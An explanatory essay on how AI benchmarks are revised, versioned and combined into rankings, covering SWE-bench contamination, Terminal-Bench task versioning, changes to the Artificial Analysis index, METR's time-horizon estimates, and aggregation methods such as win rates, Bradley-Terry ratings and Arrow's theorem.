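Without a shared decision, practice varies. Anthropic still included SWE-bench Verified in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Ganhotra, Anthropic had noted in a footnote to its earlier release of Claude Opus 4.7 that its memorisation checks flagged some of the problems. Epoch AI still lists the benchmark but labels it "Flawed". It had rerun key models on an improved setup less than two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, using the 484 tasks that worked reliably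 on its computers. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reported a full new run of the official leaderboard by the benchmark's maintainers on February 19, four days before the announcement.

Some developers have stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (late November 2026) compares eight models on five coding benchmarks and leaves it out. One of the five is Cognition's own FrontierCode 2.0, so switching to a newer test can replace contamination with a conflict of interest.

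### Keeping a saturated test to catch regressions

A test that can no longer rank the best models can still show when a new model has lost an old skill. It detects small losses better than a harder test does, because results vary less by chance near the ceiling. Suppose a model passes 99% of 500 tasks and its successor passes 96%. The drop is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On a harder test of the same size, a drop from 50% to 47% is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

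On SvelteBench, a hobbyist's test of whether models can write components for the web framework Svelte, 31 models score 100%, including Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, but the newer Claude Opus 5.5 scores 93.3%. The spacing of the scores suggests 90 attempts per model, in which case Opus 5.5 failed six. A model that passes all 90 could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, and at that rate it would fail six or more about 8% of the time. A changed prompt format or a fault in the harness could also explain the lower score. The result is a reason to look at the failed attempts and run the test again, not proof that Opus 5.5 is worse at Svelte than the earlier versions.

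Operators can do this cheaply by removing the test from the main ranking and running it, or a sample of it, only on major new models. The full test also remains useful for comparing smaller models, as the earlier examples from CritPt v2 and SWE-Bench Pro V2 show.

Whether a retired test is worth keeping as a regression check depends on why the operator retired it. A saturated test can still be used this way. If a test has faulty tasks, the operator has to remove them first, because a model that stopped guessing a hidden requirement would seem to have regressed. A contaminated test is riskier, because a model that has lost the skill may still recall the answers, and its score would not drop. An obsolete test, such as one on unscrambling words, is of little use because few users would mind if a model lost that skill.

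## Revising a test without losing comparison with past results

An operator who repairs a faulty test gets more accurate scores from then on but can't compare them directly with earlier ones. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and five of them reject correct solutions. In March, model A passes 70 tasks, none of them among the five. The operator then repairs the five, and in June model B passes 73 tasks, including four of the repaired ones. On the old version, B would have scored 69, one point below A. On the new version, A could score anywhere from 70 to 75, depending on how many of the repaired tasks it passes, so readers can't tell from the published scores of 70 and 73 which model is better.

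Both the creators and the users of a test have reasons to leave its faults alone. According to the Terminal-Bench team, benchmark creators want AI companies to adopt their tests and don't like to point out flaws in them. People who build or choose agents don't want to deal with many versions of the same test.

### Reuse, regrade or rerun

The team's solution comes from software development, where a version number such as 2.1.3 has separate parts for major changes, minor changes and patches. Every task gets its own version number, and the kind of change determines what the operator does with old results:

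- A patch doesn't meaningfully affect scores. It might correct a comment in the task's files, for example. The operator reuses the old results.
- A minor change affects only the verifier, the test code that checks the agent's work. The operator regrades the files saved from earlier runs. This requires the verifier to run in its own container, a closed software environment separate from the agent's.
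- A major change significantly alters the environment in which the agent works. Every model has to attempt the task again.

The largest change to any task determines the benchmark's version number, so a major change to one task produces a new major version of the whole benchmark. Each leaderboard belongs to one version. When a new version comes out, the Harbor software compares it with the stored runs and identifies which ones to repeat.

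A hypothetical benchmark has 89 tasks and 40 models on its leaderboard. Each model attempts each task three times, for a total of 10,680 runs. The maintainers make major changes to three tasks and minor changes to five.

| Change | Tasks | Runs (tasks × 3 × 40) | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3 | 360 | Reruns the models |
| Minor | 5 | 600 | Regrades saved files |
| Patch or none | 81 | 9,720 | Reuses the results |

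Repeating only 3.4% of the runs gives all 40 models a score on the corrected test. The number of changed tasks also limits how far a score can move. With eight of 89 tasks changed, a model's score can rise by at most nine percentage points, and only if the model failed all eight before the change and passed them all afterwards.

Larger repairs save fewer runs. If the maintainers made major changes to 28 tasks, the number that needed repair in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the operator of this leaderboard would have to repeat 3,360 runs, or 31% of the total. Each new task adds 120 runs. Removing a task requires no runs, though it changes every model's average.

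### When the rules fail

The procedure fails first for old models. If developers have withdrawn five of the 40 models, 45 of the 360 reruns are impossible, but the operator can still calculate a range for each missing score. A withdrawn model that averaged 60% on the 86 tasks without major changes would score between 58.0% and 61.3% on all 89, depending on how it did on the other three. If that range is too wide to rank the model, the operator can compare all 40 models on the 86 tasks alone, or leave the five on the old leaderboard. It is better to run a model one last time before its developer withdraws it, but the operator needs to have the new tasks ready by then.

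Regrading also depends on what the operator kept. If the harness stored only "pass" or "fail", there is nothing to regrade, so even a minor change requires rerunning the test, as a major one would. The same is true if the verifier ran inside the agent's environment and needed a program that the agent had left running.

Labelling a change a patch means judging that it won't affect scores, which can be wrong. Rewording an unclear instruction may look harmless, but an agent that misunderstood the old wording may now pass the task. Maintainers would be sensible to run a few models on the patched task and call the change major if their scores change.

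Finally, version numbers for tasks don't cover changes outside the tasks. A new scaffold or step limit can affect every run at once. Artificial Analysis has used three versions of Terminal-Bench in its index since September 2025, and each came with new running conditions:

| Version | In the index | Tasks | Scaffold | Limits per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Hard | September 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | Terminus 2 | 100 steps, 1 million input tokens |
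| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | June to September 2026 | 89 | Terminus 2 | 250 steps, no token limit |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Since September 2026 | 66 | mini-swe-agent | 500 steps |

Even if the same task appears in two of these versions, its old results can't automatically be reused. Artificial Analysis reports that the step limits on the first two versions mostly stopped models that were stuck in a loop and made no consistent difference to performance. That makes the limits less of a concern, but the scaffold also changed, which can matter far more, as the CORE-Bench results showed.

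### The Artificial Analysis index from version 3.0 to 5.0.1

An index that combines several tests has more parts to revise. This is how Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index over 14 months, leaving out most changes of weight:

| Version and start | Entered | Left | Regraded, revised or rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, September 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support) | None | None |
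| 4.0, January 2026 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | New graders for GDPval-AA and AA-Omniscience |
| 4.1, June 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench (following instructions) | GDPval-AA v2, with human experts set at 1,000 |
| 4.1.1, August 2026 | None | None | New grader for HLE, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience; new τ³-Banking data and grader |
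| 4.2, September 2026 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | SciCode regraded; AA-LCR revised |
| 4.3, September 2026 | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Better image handling in GDP.pdf |
| 4.3.1, September 2026 | None | None | New judges for comparisons in AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA |
| 4.3.2, September 2026 | None | None | New rating method for the same two tests; new anchor for GDPval-AA |
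| 5.0, October 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, HLE, original CritPt | AA-Omniscience v1.1 |
| 5.0.1, November 2026 | None | None | All models regraded on CritPt v2 |

None of the nine tests in version 5.0.1 was in version 3.0 in the same form. Even between versions 4.3 and 5.0, which were only weeks apart, the index changed so much that new or revised tests made up more than 65% of the weight. A score from September 2025 is therefore barely comparable with a current one, although the index has kept its name.

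Some entries in the last column were simple repairs. SciCode had stopped each script after 60 seconds, so slow but correct code failed. Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded. Other entries changed what a score meant. In June, a GDPval-AA rating of 1,000 meant the level of human experts. The September revision instead anchored the scale to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, at 1,600, so July and October ratings are on different scales.

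Artificial Analysis reports that models scored on average two points lower on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience than on version 1, with a median difference of 0.6. Since the average is much larger than the median, a few models must have dropped much more than the rest. Readers comparing an old score with a new one can use these figures to judge roughly how much of the change came from the new questions, though the average is a poor guide to the effect on any particular model.

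### How a 3-point gap became a 12-point gap

The best open-weight entry went from 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 to 12 points behind on version 5, and Artificial Analysis wrote that open-weight models "fall further behind in v5".

On version 5, the two entries were Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46. Kimi's developer had not yet released the model's weights when version 5 launched, so calling it open-weight depended on a future release. The best models with downloadable weights then scored 32 points, 26 behind Claude Opus 5.5.

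The published scores on individual tests show where most of the 12 points come from:

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 15% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 10% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 28% at most | 15% | 2.7 points or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61% | 45% | 10% | 1.6 points |

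(The 28% on FrontierCode is the score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best open-weight model on that test, so Kimi can't have scored higher.) These four tests, all added in version 5, make up half of the index and account for about 11 of the 12 points. The two models score nearly the same on the other half, partly because Kimi has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

The same difference in performance also spans more points on version 5 than on version 4.3. GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings were 10 points apart on version 4.3 and 20 points apart on version 5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the spread grew from 20 points to 29. If the 3-point gap between open and closed models had grown by the same factors, it would have become 4 to 6 points without any change in the mix of skills tested. This estimate is crude, because more effort doesn't help equally on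 every test, but it suggests that the new mix of tests accounts for at least half of the new gap.

Version 5 measures some things better. CritPt v2 corrects questions that were plainly faulty, and the harder tests leave more room for the strongest models' scores to differ. Private questions are another improvement, but they probably aren't the main cause of the wider gap, because two public tests, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, contribute nearly seven of the 11 points.

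In other respects version 5 is different rather than better. Terminal-Bench-Science now counts for 15%, so a lead in running scientific software at a command line affects the result more than it did. That might suit a laboratory, but it matters little to an office that wants help with documents. Version 5 may even be worse for comparing weaker models, because most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested score under 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Neither gap is the true distance between open and closed models, because that distance depends on the work. To show that version 5 is the better index overall, Artificial Analysis would need evidence from outside the index, such as evidence that its ranking more accurately predicts which models produce work that customers accept.

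An operator can make a change like this easier to interpret by publishing results from both versions for the same models during an overlap period. Replacing one test at a time would also show readers how each replacement affected the gap. To track trends over time, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index with one continuous scale.

### METR's time horizon

Reporting results in natural units such as hours may not keep them comparable when a test's tasks change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. It doesn't measure how long an AI can work on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and agents usually finish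 the ones they can do several times faster than people.

METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where no successful time exists, researchers estimate one. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which p is 50%), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model should pass 82% of its attempts at one-hour tasks and 37% at 30-hour tasks.

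### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

METR published its first estimates in March 2025 and a revised version, 1.1, in early 2026. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR says it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, an agent could cheat, or the scoring had errors. In 13 of the 53 updated tasks, only the estimate of human time changed, and that change didn't require new runs.

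METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Very little of its data for version 1.1 came from version 1.0. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 24,008 runs in the public data for version 1.1, of which 1,707, or 7%, also appear in the data for version 1.0.

Only 14 of the 33 models with old estimates got new ones. Some models were no longer publicly available, and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. The three oldest, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed a substantially different scaffold. METR ran o1-preview and an early GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software before OpenAI withdrew them.

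To separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on Vivaria and 6.0 on Inspect, and o3's was 94 and 78. Both models did significantly better on Vivaria when METR compared their scores task by task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was longer on Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122 on Vivaria, but the difference was within a wide margin of error. On the new tasks, three models had almost the same horizon on both systems. METR concluded that most of the revision came from the new task suite and from chance. Its approach is a good example for other operators because it changes one thing at a time.

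The trend changed more than one would expect from the software comparison. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises growth over a year from a factor of 4.6 to 6.9. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. It stayed at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but METR calculated that trend with the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

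Growth looked faster on version 1.1 because older models' time horizons fell and newer models' rose. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although neither model had changed. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on version 1.0 and 59 times as long on version 1.1, or nearly six doublings instead of four. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

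The new doubling time of 131 days lies just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is only limited reassurance that the two versions are consistent. The interval allows for drawing an entirely new set of tasks. Because the two versions share 155 tasks, their results should agree more closely than the interval implies.

Later work may explain why the horizon is so sensitive. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Within the two-to-30-minute range, a small change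 in ability or in the choice of tasks can move a horizon by many minutes, which may partly explain what happened to GPT-4.

### The modelling error of March 2026

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The calculation had included a penalty on steep slopes (regularization), which made every curve slightly too flat. METR explains that this lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so a flatter curve through its results reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

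Claude Opus 4.6 had just taken the top place on the chart. The AGI Progress Journal, a newsletter, recorded its original horizon as 14 hours 30 minutes. METR's corrected figure is 11 hours 59 minutes, about 17% less.

Terminal-Bench's three categories don't cover this kind of revision. No task, run or grade had changed, and METR only had to refit the curves to stored results. It kept the version label 1.1 and noted the correction in the chart's update log. As a result, there are two quite different horizons in circulation for the same model and version, and readers need the date to know which one a source uses. Giving the analysis its own version number would prevent this confusion.

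### Running out of long tasks

Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31. The added long tasks made estimates more precise for a while. The upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon on version 1.0 to 2.3 times on version 1.1.

Opus 4.6 arrived two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and used up that gain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives its time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. Cotra wrote that the suite was nearly saturated and that she didn't take the specific number literally.

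With so few long tasks, the estimate for a strong model depends heavily on its results on shorter ones. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though these results were strictly better. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even occasional failures there flatten the curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length.

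A handful of tasks can affect a result just as much. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Opus 4.6 is also generally good at this type of task, so METR suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can move the result.

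The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are likely to be ones whose length was overestimated. One attempt to correct for this lowered the time horizons of frontier models by around 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

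On May 8, 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. The chart could then show that a new model was very capable, but could hardly measure how much more capable it was than the previous one.

### The time horizon in late 2026

METR (2026) relied on five difficult tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, over ten business days of access. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR mainly wanted to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. A time horizon estimate far beyond the length of the old suite's longest tasks could not have answered that question.

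METR's time horizon chart got a new set of tasks on November 20, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR, and the staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

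The new suite can measure higher levels of ability, but it measures human time less well. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human times are estimates and that only a few tasks require judgement. This trade is understandable, because paying several experts to spend a week each on the same task would be expensive. But if the estimates are as rough as they were in version 1.1, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take a person 10 hours or 160. Using many tasks partly cancels out independent errors, but it would not correct a tendency to overestimate all the times.

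Such errors probably affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty in the human times affects METR's results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time. The check also didn't vary the choice of tasks, although a change in tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth between versions 1.0 and 1.1.

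Faisal, citing The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that time horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. On version 1.1, the doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days. The longer figure isn't evidence that progress has slowed, because the tasks have changed and the two trends cover different models. News reports already mix up the versions. Newsroom America writes that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but METR's first estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was seven months. Four months is close to the later estimate of 131 days, from version 1.1.

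## Combining scores from one suite into a ranking

When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Each model led on some tests, so which one ranks first depends on how the operator combines the results. Most platforms use a weighted average, a mean win rate, or ratings fitted to pairwise comparisons.

### The weighted average

To calculate a weighted average, the operator multiplies a model's score on each test (s) by the test's weight (w) and adds up the results:

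index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The weights sum to 1. Artificial Analysis uses these in version 5.0.1:

| Test | Weight | What enters the average |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Rescaled Elo rating |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Share of objectives completed, or zero for a task with a forbidden change |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Share of answers that meet every criterion |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Rubric score, or zero after a blocking fault |
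| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Share of runs passed |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Share of runs passed |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Share of attempts correct |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | Share of questions answered correctly |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | 1 minus the hallucination rate |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Share of questions answered correctly |

Changing the weights can change a close ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by four points on FrontierCode (46% to 42%) and trails it by four on Terminal-Bench-Science (59% to 63%). If Artificial Analysis moved 10 points of weight from the first test to the second, Opus would lose 0.10 × 4 = 0.4 points on each test, and its one-point overall lead would shrink by 0.8. Because the published totals are rounded, the current lead could be between almost zero and almost two points, so the change might put GPT-6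 Astra first.

An average also treats a point on one test as equal to a point on any other, which can be misleading. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores about 25%, so only scores above that reflect ability. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes a correction that sets random guessing at 0 and the maximum score at 100 before averaging. A score of 40% on the four-option test becomes (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 20%.

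Some components reward behaviour that is of little use on its own. A model that declined all the AA-Omniscience questions would have no hallucinations and would still get five index points.

### The mean win rate

The original HELM ranked models by how often they beat one another. With m models and n tests, a model's mean win rate is:

mean win rate = wins over other models / (n × (m − 1))

A win rate of 0.7 means that the model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen test 70% of the time. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) preferred this to an average because HELM's tests use different metrics. It is unclear what an average of those metrics means, whereas a win means the same thing on every test. They acknowledge one drawback, that a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison.

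That dependence can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, models A and B take three tests, and then C and D take the same tests. The table lists the models from best to worst.

| Test | A and B only | With C and D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |

When only A and B are compared, A wins two of the three tests and leads by a win rate of 0.67 to 0.33. With two more models added, each model faces three others on three tests, for nine comparisons. A wins six of them, three on each of the first two tests, for a win rate of 0.67. B wins seven, two on each of the first two tests and three on the third, for a win rate of 0.78. B now leads, although neither model's scores have changed and A still beats B on two of the three tests.

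The same thing happened on HELM. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* reports that the top two models, OpenAI's davinci-2 and Cohere XXL, switched places depending on whether a weaker model, Cohere Medium, was in the comparison. A smaller version of a model tends to have the same strengths as the larger one but lower scores. The larger version therefore beats it on nearly every test, while rivals with different strengths beat it on only some. Since developers often release a model in several sizes, such reversals may not be rare. A developer could also cause one deliberately by submitting many slightly worse copies of its model.

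### HELM's return to the average

Some later HELM leaderboards, including Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) and the HELM Long Context leaderboard from September 2025, rank models by mean score instead. Neither announcement explains the choice, but the drawback that the HELM team acknowledged in 2023 is a likely reason. HELM may not change its method again soon, since its *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new features and new evaluations on its leaderboards.

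The Long Context results show how much a ranking can depend on the method used to combine scores. The leaderboard has 11 models and five tests of how well they use long inputs. The win rates below are calculated from the published scores, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Model | Mean score | Rank | Mean win rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 2 | 0.65 | 5 |
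| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 5 | 0.72 | 2 |

GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick swap second and fifth place depending on whether models are ranked by average score or by win rate. Maverick scores higher on three of the five tests, though on one of them by only 0.001. GPT-4.1 mini leads on the other two by 4 and 9 percentage points. An average reflects the size of those leads, while a win rate counts only which model is ahead. With 100 questions per test, the gaps between second and fifth place could easily be due to chance.

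Equal weights didn't give the five tests equal influence either. One test scores summaries of novels by how closely their wording matches a reference summary. Its scores run from 0.110 to 0.176, so the difference between the best and worst model moves the mean by 1.3 points. On one of the question-answering tests, scores run from 0.56 to 0.88, so that difference moves the mean by 6.4 points.

### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

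For part of AA-Briefcase, a judge model picks the better of two submissions or declares a tie. To turn many such verdicts into a scale, operators use a rating method such as Elo, which comes from chess. The expected chance that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R is a model's rating. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, and a 400-point lead means 91%.

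The original Elo method adjusts both players' ratings after each game, so the result depends on the order of the games. This suits people, who improve or decline, but a released model usually stays the same. Operators therefore often fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons at once. It gives each model a strength s, with

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

and finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Taking 400 × log₁₀(s) puts the strengths on the Elo scale, and many leaderboards call the resulting numbers Elo ratings.

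Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 75 of 100. The odds are 1.5 to 1 and 3 to 1, so the expected odds of A beating C are 4.5 to 1, or 82%. On the Elo scale, A is 70 points above B and B is 191 above C. If A then beats C in only half of their comparisons, no set of ratings can match all three results, so the fitted ratings only approximate them. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all by the same margin, the three models get equal ratings, and a reader would see a tie with no sign of the cycle.

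Ratings can also depend on which models are compared. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks models by total wins, just as the mean win rate does. In the earlier example, if each test counts as one comparison, A is about 120 points ahead of B. After C and D are added, B is about 75 points ahead of A, assuming C and D split their comparisons with each other evenly.

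Judges make mistakes, and ignoring those mistakes makes the gaps between ratings too small. Artificial Analysis therefore uses Crowd-BT, a version of Bradley-Terry that includes a term for the judge's quality. Suppose model A's work is better than model B's 90% of the time, and the judge picks the right winner 90% of the time. A then wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the verdicts. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would put A 263 points ahead, while a fit that allows for the judge's errors would recover the correct lead of 382.

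### Adding an Elo rating to an average

Bradley-Terry ratings have no natural zero, since adding 500 to every rating changes none of the predictions. That is why AA-Briefcase needs its anchor, GPT-5.5 at 1,000. Artificial Analysis converts each model's rating into a score between 0 and 1:

score = clamp((Elo − 500) / 2000)

The clamp sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes (1812 − 500) / 2000 = 65.6%, which adds 9.8 points to the index at a weight of 15%. GPT-5.5's rating of 1,000 becomes 25% and adds 3.75 points.

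The 2,000 in the formula works like a second weight. With this range, a 100-point Elo gain adds 0.75 points to the index. If Artificial Analysis had chosen a range of 1,000, the same gain would add 1.5 points, although the official weight would still be 15%. The correction for judge errors also affects the index. In the example above, it widens the gap by 118 Elo points, or about 0.9 index points, which is nearly as large as Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra.

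New comparisons can change every AA-Briefcase rating, so Artificial Analysis freezes the rating used in the index when it adds a model. This stops a new release from altering older models' totals. But two models added months apart may have ratings based on different sets of opponents, and the test's own leaderboard can come to differ from the values in the index. Artificial Analysis may also change the conversion as models improve, which would require a new version of every total.

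### What Arrow's theorem implies

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system based on rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to AI by treating tests as voters and models as candidates. With three or more models, no method that uses only the ranking on each test can meet all of these conditions:

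- If every test ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two.
- No single test always decides the result.
- The method produces a consistent ranking for every possible combination of test rankings.

The mean win rate fails the second condition, as the example with C and D showed. The theorem implies that any other method based only on rankings will also fail at least one of the conditions.

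Arrow's theorem doesn't imply that every ranking is arbitrary. Its conditions cover all possible combinations of rankings, and a real suite may never produce the ones that cause problems. The theorem also doesn't apply to weighted averages, which use the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. With a weighted average, adding model C can't change the order of A and B, provided the scores, scales and weights stay fixed. If an operator instead set the best model's score on each test to 100, a new leader on a test would change the other models' scores, and adding C could then change the order of A and B.

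Averages have a different weakness, since the operator must decide how many points on one test are worth a point on another. The theorem can't show whether making that decision is worse than having a ranking that changes when someone adds a weak model.

### Diverse tests and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily rankings change in seven benchmarks that average scores, including GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, and in 11 that use win rates, including three from HELM.

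They based their measure of diversity on how much the tests disagree about the order of models. It is 0 if all tests give the same ranking and about 1 if the rankings are random. To measure sensitivity, they made changes that shouldn't matter and searched for the ones that disturbed the ranking most. For the win-rate benchmarks, they started with the top 20% of models and added a selection of the others. For the averaged benchmarks, they replaced some of the correct answers in each test with random labels, which shrinks the gaps between models on the test but keeps their order.

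Benchmarks with more diverse tests had less stable rankings. Among benchmarks that average scores, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs that switched order and 0.77 with the largest move by any single model. For benchmarks that use win rates, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. These are less certain because the researchers had to estimate missing scores to calculate diversity.

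| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs that switched order | Largest move, as a share of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

These figures describe the worst case. Replacing labels has the same effect on the ranking as reducing a test's weight, and the search could cut some tests to 1% of their original weight or less, which few operators would do. A milder version of the search kept at least half of each test's labels, so no test had more than twice the weight of another. Even then, one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard moved by 45% of the ranking's length.

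The plotted trend also includes two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tests and one with random scores. If the correlations include them too, they are probably stronger than they would be for real benchmarks alone. Part of the trade-off is arithmetic, because the order of the models depends on the weights only when the tests disagree. The version 5 index is diverse in this sense, since six different models lead its nine tests.

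### When majority votes give a consistent ranking

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply that Arrow's last condition is unrealistic for benchmarks, because metrics tend to disagree in regular ways. For example, a larger model is often more accurate but slower. If the possible disagreements are limited enough, a simple majority vote, which ranks A above B if more metrics favour A than B, can meet the other conditions. In the example with four models, A would stay ahead of B whichever other models were added.

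Majority votes can fail by producing a cycle. On HELM's formal logic questions, three metrics gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length (shorter is better), Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another on two of the three metrics, so no model wins on most metrics against both of the others. The researchers searched through combinations of models and metrics and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects that HELM covers.

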